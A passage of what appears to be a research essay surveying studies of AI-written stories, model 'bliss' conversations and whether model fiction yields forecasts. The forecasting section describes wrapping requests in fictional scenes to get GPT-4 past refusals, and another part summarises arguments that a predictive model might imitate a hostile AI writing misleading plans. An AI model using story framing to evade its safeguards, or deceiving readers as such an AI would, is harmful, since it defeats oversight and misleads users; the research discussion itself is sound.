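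The absence of artificial minds should not count for too much, because a library that ends in 1930 contains them. Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) argues that machines may evolve to dominate people, and in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) robots kill nearly all of humanity. Spiritualists and theosophists often wrote about minds merging. If talkie wrote such things, it could still have drawn them from the library. A reference to language models or to Roko's basilisk could not have come from there, unless later text had leaked in.

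None of these studies gave talkie's base model and its twin the same opening and compared the futures they wrote. This would be fairly easy, since both models are public. The opening could come from the collage, whose first six headings end in 1919, before talkie's cutoff. With three hundred unselected continuations from each model, an experimenter could estimate the frequency of a theme that occurs in 10% of them to within about 3.4 percentage points. Machines that dream would probably have come from modern writing if they turned up only in the twin's continuations, and more likely from older books or janus's choice of quotations if they were equally common in both.

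## What models write about AI when nobody selects the output

That comparison would need only a few hundred unselected continuations, and researchers have already collected tens of thousands from ordinary modern chatbots. In most of these studies, they asked for many separate stories and counted what was in them. In a few, they let a model continue for dozens of turns with hardly any steering.

### Love stories with artificial humans

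In *Experimental narratives*, Beguš (2023) gave people and chatbots the same two openings, with no instruction except to continue the story. In one opening, a human creates an artificial human and falls in love with it. In the other, somebody else falls in love with it. The plot is best known from Ovid's tale of Pygmalion, who falls in love with a statue he has carved. In June 2019, before the public could use large language models, 250 Americans wrote one story each for a small payment. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 40 stories each at their default settings.

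Every story involved a scientific or technological invention. The human writers wrote about loneliness (25 stories) and grief (11), as well as violence, obsession and public disapproval. In one of their stories, a man has a replica of his dead partner and buys it the clothes she used to wear. The replica comes to resent being thought less real than other people. In another, two perfect artificial partners meet while out shopping and leave their makers for each other.

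GPT's stories usually begin in a faraway city where a brilliant scientist builds a humanoid that nobody can tell from a person. The romance with the humanoid becomes a symbol of social progress, and the story ends with a moral such as "love knows no boundaries". Few of the romances fail. Beguš found that GPT-3.5's stories in particular hardly differed from one another.

The machine-written stories were less traditional about gender, however. About a quarter had a woman as the creator, compared with a tenth of the human ones, and a quarter of GPT-4's stories had a same-sex couple. Beguš cites an earlier finding that GPT-3's characters were more often male, as in books. The later models did not simply reproduce that imbalance. Post-training is a likely reason, although GPT-3 and GPT-4 differ in many other ways.

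These are small samples from models that are now several generations old. The openings set up a love story, so the lack of violence in GPT's answers doesn't show what it would have written in a thriller. The samples were also not fully independent, since one story continued the plot of the previous one even though Beguš had started a new chat.

A newer collection, *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026), deals with AI more directly. It asked several models for animal fables about AI and people, some of them in the persona of Sydney, the erratic early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The plan covered 4,536 combinations of topic, model and animals, but the models refused some of them. The original Sydney persona caused problems in every model when the topic was the model's own situation. GPT-4o, for example, declined to write one such fable and offered a tale about a whale and a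 shark "with general themes" instead. When the models did write about their situation, they wrote less. Post-training can thus filter the output even when no person selects it, and a count of themes in the finished fables will miss the ones that a model declined to write.

### What models write when any story will do

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for stories without specifying a subject. They sent each model "Write a story" and four near-identical requests, 1,000 times each, and kept all 20,000 results. A lighthouse appears in 51% of the stories, a character called Elias in 26.5%, and at least one of eleven words, most of them names and occupations, in 88.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

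None of the eleven words refers to a machine that thinks. The typical occupations are clockmaker, baker, fisherman and librarian, and Hamilton and Mimno describe the world of these stories as idyllic and pre-modern. With no topic in the prompt, these models mostly wrote about people who look after old things. A chatbot's story about a suffering AI may therefore reflect its prompt, even if someone presents it as what the model writes when left alone. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) found a similar pattern in GPT-4o-mini, whose stories set in many countries shared much the same plot and focused on heritage and tradition.

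For *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) had a model infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to five current models. Together, the original and generated stories numbered 61,608 and averaged about 5,000 words. Another model then answered 304 questions about each story.

| | Human stories | Machine-written stories |
|---|---|---|
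| The narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| The resolution is inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |

The moralising that Beguš noticed in 2023 was therefore still present three years later, in models from five companies and across thousands of premises. Because a model did the scoring, Russell and colleagues had people check 240 of its answers, and the agreement was good. The comparison still puts the models at a disadvantage, because thousands of published authors will vary more than any five authors, whether those five are people or models.

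The five models' stories differ in tone. In 88% of Gemini's stories, the setting was classed as bleak and oppressive, while Claude's stories escalated the least and tended to end quietly. *CASPER in the Machine* reports that machine-written characters are more often stylised and symbolic than human-written ones. An artificial mind in such a story will probably represent an idea, which the narrator will probably state explicitly.

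### Optimism and bias in favour of AI

A model's stories may have a different tone from its advice. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models for ranked lists of five answers to questions about what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually at the top. This alone is not evidence of bias, because nobody knows how often a good adviser would recommend AI in the 2020s.

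Trabelsi and colleagues checked models' salary estimates against official records. They paired AI jobs with other jobs in the same occupation, industry, state and year, and asked the models to estimate the pay. The actual pay for the AI jobs was 2.7% higher, but the models' estimates rose by 10% when the researchers changed only the job title, from the ordinary one to the AI one. All eleven models overestimated AI salaries by more than they overestimated the others.

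*OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether models give good outcomes higher probabilities than they should. It paired each of 60 scenarios with an inverted version to reveal any consistent lean towards the good outcome. Fourteen of the sixteen models leaned towards optimism, while Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet leaned towards pessimism. Yet Claude is also the model best known for long conversations that end in expressions of bliss, so the mood of a model's prose doesn't reliably indicate the probabilities it assigns.

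*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that when models simulate conversations between people, they write more agreement, praise and optimism than real conversations contain, and give the speakers more prestigious jobs. If two chatbots each respond a little more warmly than people would, a long exchange between them could become very warm.

### Mode collapse

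Mode collapse is a model's tendency to give nearly the same answer each time. It is named after the mode, which in statistics is the most common value. *Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on a very short story by Kafka, in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. Xu and colleagues cut the story before that reply and had GPT-4 continue it 100 times. None of the continuations resembled Kafka's ending. In 50 of them, the policeman tells the man to take the second left, and in 18, the second right. A bakery appears in 16, though someone who read only one of these might think it was an original detail.

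They measured this repetition by cutting a story at successive points, sampling new continuations from each point, and counting how many contained a given plot element. An element that appears in a share p of the continuations scores −log p, so one found in half of them scores 0.69 and one found in 1% scores 4.6. The final score is an average that gives more weight to the earlier cuts. Elements from GPT-4's and LLaMA-3's stories kept reappearing, even in each other's continuations, while elements from human stories rarely did. The test somewhat favours human writers because it measures how predictable a story is to a language model, but the scores agreed moderately well with people's ratings of surprise.

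In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. They used software to rate how similar the responses were in meaning. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity among one model's responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. In their best-known example, the models' metaphors about time seemed to form two groups, one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

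In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as a baseline, and such answers share no topic or format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs had a similarity score above 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains. The team also sorted 750 new metaphors for time by content. A river appears in 80.5% and a weaver in 13.6%, and the other images include a pickpocket, a sculptor, a glacier and many rarer ones. They describe this as one favourite with a long tail, and found that changing the prompt produces more variety.

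I think they are right about the yardstick, but an answer that appears four times out of five is still a strong favourite. Neither group collected answers from people, many of whom would presumably also have thought of a river. For writing about AI, the less common answers matter most, because a model that nearly always tells one story about the future may well have others that a prompt can bring out.

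Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source of the lighthouse in the training data of OLMo, the only one of their four models whose developers publish that data. The name "Elias" occurs 2.7 times per million words in contemporary novels, 4.0 in fiction from the web, 52.7 in the stories used for post-training, and 2,428 in the stories that the four models wrote. But fewer than 4% of the post-training stories contain any of the eleven words. Most of the rest are fan fiction or similar, and many include crude humour or adult content.

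A small share of the examples can still come to dominate if training keeps favouring it. Suppose one kind of story makes up 4% of what a model writes and post-training multiplies its odds by 25. The odds rise from 4:96 to 100:96, and the story then makes up 51% of the output. Forty-eight steps that each raise the odds by 7% would be enough. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and sexual material, leaving harmless lighthouse keepers. The eleven words do become more common in the later stages of OLMo's post-training data, from 3% of stories to 11%. Nobody has retrained the model without those stories to see whether Elias disappears.

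A model can only write what it has learned from text, but how often something appears in that text can be a very poor guide to how often the model will write it.

### The same openings before and after post-training

*Narrative Flattening* gave unfinished human stories to an OLMo base model and three later versions of it. The first was trained on example replies, the second also on people's preferences between replies, and the third also on tasks with checkable answers. A classifier labelled the main emotion of each sentence. The results for stories from *The New Yorker* were roughly as follows.

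| Share of sentences | Human authors | Base model | Last post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model is much more dramatic than the writers whose stories it was continuing, possibly because emotional genres are so common on the web. Post-training then makes it much less dramatic than those writers. Across stories, the base model's style varies about six times as much as the human authors', while the last version's varies about half as much. Post-training also makes five continuations of the same opening much more alike.

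Post-trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models also wrote less conflict and surprise than their base models. For Llama, conflict and surprise together fell from 68% of sentences to 35%. Part of the change at the first step may come from the prompt format, because the base model received only the story while the others received an instruction in a chat. Much of the fall in variety happens in the later steps, where the format stays the same.

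This affects how we should read the collage, because it came from a base model, which may add menace and revelation to a text even when its prompt is calmer. Similarly, the gentle futures in a chatbot's stories don't show that gentle futures dominate its training text. The experiment used ordinary fiction, so it doesn't measure how large either effect is in stories about AI.

Post-training shifts forecasts in different directions in different model families. *OptimismBench* compared base and post-trained versions and found that post-training reduced the bias in all five Qwen pairs but made Llama more optimistic in all four of its pairs. The effect seems to depend more on what a developer rewards in post-training than on post-training itself.

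### Long runs with little steering

A single short story is too short to show a model's gradual drift toward a theme. In the "Banana Quest" game from *Is Claude a mystic?*, Taylor mostly typed whatever action Claude Opus suggested. For a long time it was an ordinary quest with a wise monkey and three riddles. When Claude tried to end the game, Taylor typed "start sequel". The first strongly spiritual passage came in the sequel, at a place called the Heart of the Jungle. The game then went back to ordinary questing for a while. By the 54th message, Claude was answering a request to decode some carvings on a tree with several paragraphs about a cosmic dance of creation and destruction. Taylor estimated that such themes appear after around 30 messages and become steady at around 50.

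This is one run, quoted in excerpts, and its premise, a quest for a Golden Banana of Wisdom, was already close to allegory. The sequel may also have mattered, because stories tend to save their reflections on life for the end, and a model that has to continue past an ending may produce more of them. A reader of Taylor's post tested this by repeatedly asking Claude to continue an essay about constructing ever larger buildings. The essay went on to describe a structure so large that it transcended "the category of transcendence itself", rather than getting stuck in its conclusion.

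In the system card for Claude Opus 4, the document it published about the new model's behaviour, Anthropic reported experiments in which pairs of copies of Claude talked to each other, with no quest or human player. Fish steered them as little as possible and used software to sort the conversations by topic and mood. He told Asterisk that he had expected the spiritual material to depend heavily on steering, but it appeared with hardly any. After the philosophy, gratitude and bliss, the conversations grew calm. Many turns were nearly empty, and some contained only a candle emoji.

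His colleague Sam Bowman called this "the default outcome", especially for Opus. A prompt can steer the models elsewhere, but if they are only given a subject to discuss, they finish with it, thank each other and then drift into bliss. Bowman also tried to get something darker by writing prompts in the style of the "infinite backrooms", a collection of Claude conversations known for prophecies about the end of the world, but he got almost none of that. Unlike the bliss, those prophecies may therefore depend on their exact prompts, on selection, or on both.

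Later models from other companies behave similarly. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) had models talk to themselves and sorted each conversation into six phases, the last two being spiritual convergence and a kind of symbolic shorthand. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached those two phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed in them. A Claude model did the sorting with categories taken from earlier work on this pattern, so the sorting may have been biased towards finding it. A separate measurement compared the wording of the messages without using these categories. It found that each model's conversations ended with similar wording despite different openings, with some overlap between models, as the modest form of the model reading predicts.

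Models can also produce spiritual talk without a second speaker. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) prompted single models to keep attending to their own processing, and models from several families then described having experiences. Their descriptions were more similar to each other than those produced under any of the control prompts. Because the instruction points fairly directly at the topic, this is weaker evidence than Fish's conversations about what models write unprompted.

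### Claude Opus 5 and the unfinished message

In late July 2026, users noticed that Claude Opus 5 sometimes continued an unfinished message instead of replying to it. A typical message was "see the below" followed by a dash. *What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026) describes several hundred such outputs. They include a journal's rejection letter for a study Nicholls never conducted, a request to rewrite a story about a duck, poems, and long monologues in which Claude is frightened or divine.

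Nicholls read the outputs alone, quoted the striking ones and gave no counts, so the account is anecdotal. The most common theme was delusions linked to AI, followed by machine consciousness. Nicholls studies both, and notes on this work were stored in Claude's memory feature and so formed part of every prompt. Claims of consciousness appeared most reliably when Nicholls also began the model's reasoning with words such as "I am a". The outputs about consciousness contradicted each other: one calls Claude "the most convincing empty room ever built", and another states with certainty that Claude has experiences.

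Nicholls thought the model was behaving much like a base model, and the range of genres fits that. But phrases Claude often uses still appeared even when it was writing as a user, so post-training was still affecting its output. If the account is typical, post-training narrows what a model writes in reply to ordinary requests, but an unusual request can still produce much of the variety.

### Three explanations for the drift

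In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains the drift as a small bias that compounds. He compares it to an experiment in which people repeatedly asked ChatGPT to reproduce a picture, and each copy was slightly off in the same direction. After hundreds of copies, everyone in the picture had become a grotesque caricature of a Black person, perhaps because of a slight push towards diversity that nobody would notice in a single image. Claude's training made it friendly, compassionate and curious, and Alexander thinks the model arrived at the sort of character who has those traits, "kind of a hippie". Claude stays on topic when asked about something specific, such as flatworm genetics, but its slight inclination towards that character adds up when nothing constrains the conversation.

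The arithmetic works even if the inclination never grows. Suppose a conversation has a 5% chance per turn of entering the spiritual theme and a 1% chance per turn of leaving it again. If e is the chance of entering and l the chance of leaving, the share of runs in the theme after n turns is

e/(e + l) × (1 − (1 − e − l)ⁿ).

After 30 turns this gives 0.05/0.06 × (1 − 0.94³⁰), or 70%.

| Chance of leaving per turn | In the theme after 10 turns | After 30 turns | After 50 turns | In the long run |
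|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | 70% | 80% | 83% |
| 5% | 33% | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 19% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The chance of entering the theme is the same in every row, and the first two rows are similar after ten turns. The rows differ later because the theme is harder to leave in some than in others. Someone who tests a model only with single questions will see the theme about one time in twenty and may reasonably conclude that the model has no such tendency.

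Bowman thought Alexander's account was about right. Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, pointed out that if each copy exaggerates what the other wrote, the conversation should get more and more manic, but it calms down. Fish's doubt was that Claude has many slight tendencies, and he would not have guessed that this one would dominate nearly every time. A compounding bias explains how a slight tendency can become a large one, but not why it happens to this tendency rather than another.

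*The Void*, an essay by the blogger nostalgebraist, gives a possible answer. As Asterisk's interviewers summarise it, people working on AI safety first imagined the helpful AI assistant as a piece of science fiction, and post-training then had models play that part. In this account, the character has manners and rules but no settled identity, so the model fills the gap with whatever human writing suggests an AI would be like. When two such characters have no task, the obvious remaining subject is what they are, and there is plenty of writing on that. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) traced the imagery of Shanahan's heavily steered conversations with Claude 3 Opus to sacred texts, new religious movements, science fiction and online communities. When asked in a whisper to write about its situation, the same model wrote about "Charlie", an assistant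 who hides a truer self from a watchful organisation, a character familiar from science fiction.

Post-training may also rule out other plots. Adventures usually advance through fights, betrayals and seductions, and a model trained to avoid these still has to make something happen. In "Banana Quest", the player meets a raging tornado called the Sorrow of the Wind and has to understand its pain and heal it. The loss of conflict in *Narrative Flattening* and the refused Sydney fables both fit this explanation. It works less well for Fish's conversations, because two chatbots that have finished with a topic could move on to cooking without breaking any rule.

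The three explanations can work together. In terms of the table, an assistant filled in from fiction would enter the theme more often, the lack of other plots would make the theme harder to leave, and compounding would amplify both effects.

### What would separate them

The simplest test would be to run Fish's conversations again with the same model playing two retired bus drivers. If the assistant character is the source, talk of consciousness should become rare. If a general warmth is compounding, the bus drivers should still express more and more gratitude, though perhaps about other subjects.

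Researchers could also run this test on a base model by giving it a transcript to continue. If the text drifts to the same theme when the transcript names two AIs, but not when it names two people, the theme comes from writing about AI and can appear without post-training. If the text never reaches that theme, post-training is necessary. Repeating the test on each intermediate version of the model, as *Narrative Flattening* did for short fiction, would show at which stage the theme appears.

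To test whether the lack of other plots matters, someone would have to train two versions of a model that differ only in how much violence and sex they may write, and have both run "Banana Quest" many times. Comparing different companies' models wouldn't work, because they differ in too many other ways.

Interrupting a conversation would help measure the compounding. Once two models have settled into bliss, the experimenter gives them a tax return to complete and then lets them talk freely again. If they go back to bliss within a turn or two, the earlier text is probably the cause. The experimenter can check by deleting that text and repeating the test. If the models now take as long to reach bliss as they did the first time, the accumulated conversation was what brought them back so quickly. If they still get there quickly, the tax return may have been the only thing keeping them away.

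Some existing results count against particular explanations. The four models in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* come from four companies, so a quirk of Claude's personality probably isn't the explanation, although companies may train on similar text or on each other's outputs. "Banana Quest" reached its cosmic dance with no mention of AI in the prompt, so the theme doesn't depend on a conversation about what Claude is. The bliss also appeared in conversations that Bowman had deliberately started in a darker direction, so the opening words cannot be the whole explanation.

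## Whether stories set in the future contain usable forecasts

A language model learns how often people write about an event, which can be very different from how often the event happens. Suppose one flight in a million crashes, each crash leads to 500 newspaper articles, and one safe flight in 100,000 gets an article. Ten million flights then produce about 5,000 articles about crashes and 100 about safe flights. A model that predicts newspaper text perfectly will describe a crash in about 98% of the articles it writes about flights.

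Newspapers report some results whatever they are, such as which film wins the Oscar for Best Picture and the monthly US unemployment rate. Writing about these results matches the world much more closely, so a story about them has the best chance of containing a usable forecast.

### ChatGPT and the 2022 Oscars

Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on both kinds of event between April and June 2023. OpenAI gave both models' training cutoff as September 2021, so the questions were about 2022. In the direct prompt, the researchers listed the nominees for an award and asked which was most likely to win. In the story prompt, they listed the same nominees and asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony, ending with the presenter announcing the winner. Two assistants with separate accounts ran each prompt 50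 times on each model.

| Award and actual winner | GPT-4, asked directly | GPT-4, story | GPT-3.5, story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor: Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% | 2% |
| Best Actor: Will Smith | 19% | 97% | 80% |
| Best Supporting Actress: Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% | 73% |
| Best Actress: Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% | at most 31% |
| Best Picture: *CODA* | 2% | 18% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of all 100 runs, including those in which GPT-4 made no prediction, so the table overstates how much better the stories did than the direct prompt. Asked directly about Best Actor, GPT-4 declined to predict in almost half the runs and named several people in another 26. It chose one person in only 26 runs, and picked Smith in 19 of those (73%). For Best Actress, Chastain's share of the runs that gave any answer was about 22%, compared with 42% in the stories.

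Pham and Cunningham suspected that OpenAI had discouraged predictions because people might use them for gambling or financial advice. They used a medical example to show how a story can get around such a barrier. GPT-4 wouldn't diagnose a headache and blood in the urine, but when they asked for a scene from a Tennessee Williams play, it wrote one in which a doctor listed the possible causes. They also left open the possibility that storytelling itself improves a model's predictions. Repeating the prediction experiment on a base model, which hasn't been trained to refuse, would help separate the two explanations.

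The share of stories in which something happens is also a poor guide to how confident anyone should be that it will happen. In GPT-3.5's stories, J. K. Simmons won Best Supporting Actor 83% of the time and Olivia Colman won Best Actress 69% of the time, but neither won in reality.

### Inflation as told by the Fed chair

Both models refused every direct request for monthly inflation and unemployment figures. Pham and Cunningham then asked for scenes in which a speaker looks back on the past year and reads out the numbers month by month. When the speaker was an unnamed economist lecturing to undergraduates, the numbers were mostly wrong. They were more accurate when the speaker was Jerome Powell, then chair of the US central bank.

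GPT-4's fictional Jerome Powell did best on unemployment. His figures were close together and followed the actual decline, and their range included the true rate every month. His inflation figures were closer to the expectations American consumers reported to the University of Michigan than to actual inflation, which reached 9.1% in June 2022. A model that has learned what people say about prices could easily produce this result.

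GPT-4's inflation figures also varied about as much for near months as for distant ones. For October 2021, just after the training cutoff, the middle 90% ran from 2.5% to 6.25%, and the range was about as wide for most of the following year, although a good forecaster is more certain about next month than about next summer. When the prompt added true information about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the Western embargo on Russian oil and gas, the figures fell and became less accurate, even though a cut in energy supplies usually pushes prices up.

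### Whether the answers were already in the training text

In Virgil's *Aeneid*, the ghost of Anchises foretells the reign of Augustus, who was already ruling when Virgil wrote the poem (Michalowicz, 2023). A model can "predict" in the same way if its training text contains the outcome. Researchers call this lookahead bias. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a company that announces a loan. The training text often includes both the announcement and later articles about the market's reaction, so the model learns that the announcement came before a sharp rise in the share price.

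Pham and Cunningham checked for this with questions they thought nobody could have answered from text written before the cutoff. They asked for the last four teams in the 2022 US college basketball tournament, its champion, winning lottery numbers, and the highest-grossing films of early 2022. Both models failed every question with both kinds of prompt. The assistants also left ChatGPT's web browsing off.

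These checks make it unlikely that the models were looking up answers, but they can't rule out a few leaked articles. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 says that the model's training data include a small amount of text from after September 2021. The 2022 Oscars were unusually likely to be in it, because Will Smith hit the presenter Chris Rock on stage and people wrote about it for months. Lottery numbers were less likely to be in it, because hardly anyone writes about them.

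The results are mixed evidence on whether GPT-4 predicted the winners or recalled them. DeBose won in 99% of GPT-4's stories, although *West Side Story*, the film she won for, didn't open until December 2021. A model might have predicted this because Rita Moreno had won the same award for the same role sixty years earlier. GPT-4 also had Kotsur win every time, while GPT-3.5, with the same stated cutoff, had him win twice, which looks more like recall than prediction. But a model trained on reports of the ceremony should have named the Best Picture winner, and GPT-4 usually got it wrong. Five awards from one evening are too few to settle the question.

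Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead bias in pretrained language models*, proposed a more direct test, using events that nobody could have predicted from the information in the prompt. If a model reads a company's conference call from the autumn of 2019 and lists a pandemic among the coming risks, it is almost certainly drawing on later text. They found lookahead bias both when models identified companies' risks from such calls and when models predicted election winners from candidates' biographies. They also found problems with using prompt instructions to prevent it.

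*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* uses the probabilities a model gives to the words of a prompt to estimate how likely it is that the prompt was in the training text. This estimate is called lookahead propensity. If the model's forecasts are more accurate for prompts with a higher lookahead propensity, memory is probably helping.

Developers can also control the dates of the training text, as in *DatedGPT* (2026). *NoLBERT* (2025) describes a model trained only on text from 1976 to 1995 and checked on text from 1996. The narrow range also avoids mixing up meanings from different periods. In the early 1900s "running a program" meant organising an event, but by the end of the century it usually meant executing computer code.

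The surest way to prevent a model from already knowing the answer is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does this and asks models directly for probabilities. In October 2025 the institute reported that the best human forecasters were still ahead of the best models, but that models would catch up around the end of 2026 if the trend continued. Pham and Cunningham mostly compared their stories with direct questions that the model refused to answer. Now that models answer such questions, a story is worth using only if it produces better forecasts than asking directly.

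### The year a model takes it to be

Whether a story is set in the future depends partly on what the model treats as the present. Pham and Cunningham questioned ChatGPT 19 to 21 months after its cutoff, when 2022 was already over but the model had almost no text about it. People can only use a model after its training has ended, so a model that isn't told the date should assume that it is well past its cutoff, probably by a year or more.

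In practice, models often act as if the date is earlier than their training cutoff. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) found that when Llama 2, a Meta model with a 2022 cutoff, was asked questions whose answers change over time, it mostly gave answers from around 2019. One likely reason is that people keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the training text has little about the last months before a cutoff. talkie's median guess of 1860, seventy years before its cutoff, is an extreme case. A user who asks such a model for a story set "five years from now" may get one set in a year that the training text already covers. Stating today's date in the prompt helps, but it doesn't give the model the news it is missing.

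*Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History* (2024) tests models that use documents from earlier years to predict the text of later ones. Suppose a technical term appears 10, 20 and 40 times per thousand abstracts in three successive years. A model that ignores dates will predict about 23 uses per thousand next year, the average, while one that follows the trend will predict about 80. In tests on abstracts of language technology papers, the models that used dates did better than ordinary language models on every automatic measure and in human ratings.

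If the question is what researchers will write about next year, there is almost no gap between the event and writing about it, because their abstracts are the event. The method still can't track a term that nobody has used yet, a problem that also affected talkie's surprisal for later events. A forecast of next year's vocabulary may also be little help in predicting next year's discoveries.

### Futures written by AI

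A prompt dated far in the future raises another problem. Hubinger and colleagues argued that a model good enough to predict text from the distant future would have to predict who, or what, will be writing it. If a prompt looks like a forum page from 2040, and the model expects AI systems to write most forum posts by then, the best continuation is what it expects an AI system of 2040 to write. In February 2026, Ma reported in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* on a website where AI programs post messages to one another.

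The output then depends on what the model predicts AI authors are like. The page may be useful if the model predicts that they are helpful and well informed. If it predicts that they are capable and hostile, it may write a persuasive plan designed to mislead the reader, even though the model has no hostile aim of its own. In that case, a person who asked for a report on 2040 would get an imitation of what a capable, hostile AI would want people to believe about that year.

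Asking for something remarkable can increase this risk. Hubinger and colleagues point out that getting more out of a predictive model means conditioning on something less likely. Let M be the possibility that a hostile AI wrote the document, and E the unlikely thing the prompt describes. Bayes' rule gives

P(M | E) = P(E | M) × P(M) / P(E) ≤ P(M) / P(E).

Suppose a model gives M a probability of 1%, and the prompt describes a report from 2035 containing a cure for every cancer. If the model thinks such a report is only 5% likely to exist, the chance that a hostile AI wrote it could be as high as 20%, but only if such an AI would be certain to produce the report. P(M) would usually be lower for a prompt with a nearer date.

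Hubinger and colleagues still saw a use for such prompts. Citing Lucassen and colleagues, they noted that conditioning a model on a good outcome can be much better than hoping for that outcome in the real world. This holds mainly when the model assigns a probability well below 50% that a hostile superintelligence already exists.

The argument concerns a very good predictor. Hubinger and colleagues thought the models of 2023 treated a future date as a sign of a present-day article, and a model that does this has little need to predict who will be writing in the future. Newer models have been trained on far more text by other models, so a milder version of the argument may already apply to them. A model continuing a page dated 2030 could imitate today's chatbots because it predicts that their writing will be even more common by then.

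### The collage's dated entries

The collage is a harder case than the Oscars because its entries are literary and it has no list of questions. But many of its dates have passed, so its claims about them can now be checked.

A passage counts as a prediction only if it was written before the events it describes. The passage in the collage's 2026 section about the "funhouse mirror effects" of people and AI learning from each other was almost certainly online by early 2023. janus links to the collage and quotes the passage in a comment collected in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*. The comment was a reply to Conjecture's *AGI in sight*, which appeared on February 18, 2023, and neighbouring comments in the list concern Bing's chatbot, which was then new. Another user answered that they had read the collage a few days earlier.

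The other entries are harder to date. *Claude's dark spiritual AI futurism*, Taylor's 2024 post about the rerun, mentions the collage's references to Mu, so at least some of the Mu story was there by then. But the page changed over time, so one mention doesn't date every passage. Crediting an entry with foresight requires an archived copy from before the event. The six passages below are all invented, whatever names appear under them.

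| Date in the collage | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A new model called GPT-4, trained for longer and with more computing | OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 |
| September 9, 2023 | An AI fills online discussion groups with millions of threads within hours | Nothing like this in 2023; AI agents had a social network by February 2026 |
| 2024 | A median of "2.7 years" until AIs can teach themselves to improve much faster | The median date falls between September 2026 and September 2027 |
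| 2026 | Everybody knows that whatever they do is training data for future AI | True of some writers, not of everybody |
| August 1, 2026 | The "Musk Consensus": AI leaders and Chinese officials agree that AI source code must be free | No such agreement |
| August 13, 2026 | Google, Microsoft and other large companies vanish, and the web with them | They are still here |

The GPT-4 entry is the most clearly correct forecast, but also the least impressive. The name was obvious after GPT-2 and GPT-3, and many people expected the model soon. The entry may also have gone online only weeks before the release, or after it.

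The heading for the 2.7-year estimate gives only a year, so the median could fall anywhere in a twelve-month window that opened in September 2026. AI already speeds up AI research, so a generous reader could call the estimate correct, but this is open to dispute because "much faster" has no definition. Even with a definition, one outcome couldn't refute a median, since half of the probability lies after it.

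The two August entries make definite claims that are plainly wrong. The social network seems to match the September 2023 entry only if one ignores the date and whom the site was meant for. People built the site for AI agents, whereas the AI in the collage overruns groups meant for people.

Human writing in the same form did no better. The collage's 2021 section quotes a real comment on *What would it look like if it looked like AGI was very near?*, a discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the full range of human abilities. The comment looks back from a later date, like the scenes Pham and Cunningham asked for. In a part the collage leaves out, the commenter asks why true AGI took until 2023, and AGI with a real impact on the world until 2025. Few people would now say that true AGI arrived in 2023.

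### Why hits chosen afterwards prove little

The collage has about 45 entries after it turns to 2023. If each contains three claims, a reader has 135 chances to find a match. If each claim has a 3% chance of resembling some real event by luck, the reader should expect about four matches and has a 98% chance (1 − 0.97¹³⁵) of finding at least one. A reader who also accepts matches that come a few years late, as with the AI social network, will find more.

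These claims also come from people who think a lot about AI and from text about it. Someone who writes in 2022 about machines that chat, write fiction and flood websites will look far-sighted if AI gets any better at writing. A fair test compares the claims with what an informed person would have predicted at the time, and the human-written half of the collage already contained much of that.

Taylor's comments on Claude's prophecies show how easily a description of the present can pass for a prediction. Taylor called one entry for 2023, which describes reports of AI systems that seem conscious, "largely correct, if somewhat late". But Claude wrote the entry in 2024, its training text ran into August 2023, and the prompt contained Lemoine's 2022 remarks about LaMDA, so Claude could have written it without predicting anything.

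Curation can also let later facts into a story. janus chose among code-davinci-002's continuations after the model's training cutoff, and someone who knows what has happened since then can keep the continuations that match, even without meaning to. This can happen even if the model's training data contains nothing from after the cutoff.

### A test that could settle it

A fair test would start with a list of questions about events that haven't happened yet, each with a closing date and a rule for deciding the answer. "Will the US unemployment rate for June 2027 be above 5%?" would work, but a question about whether AI will have transformed society would be too vague. The experimenters would publish the questions, prompts, model settings and scoring rule before generating anything.

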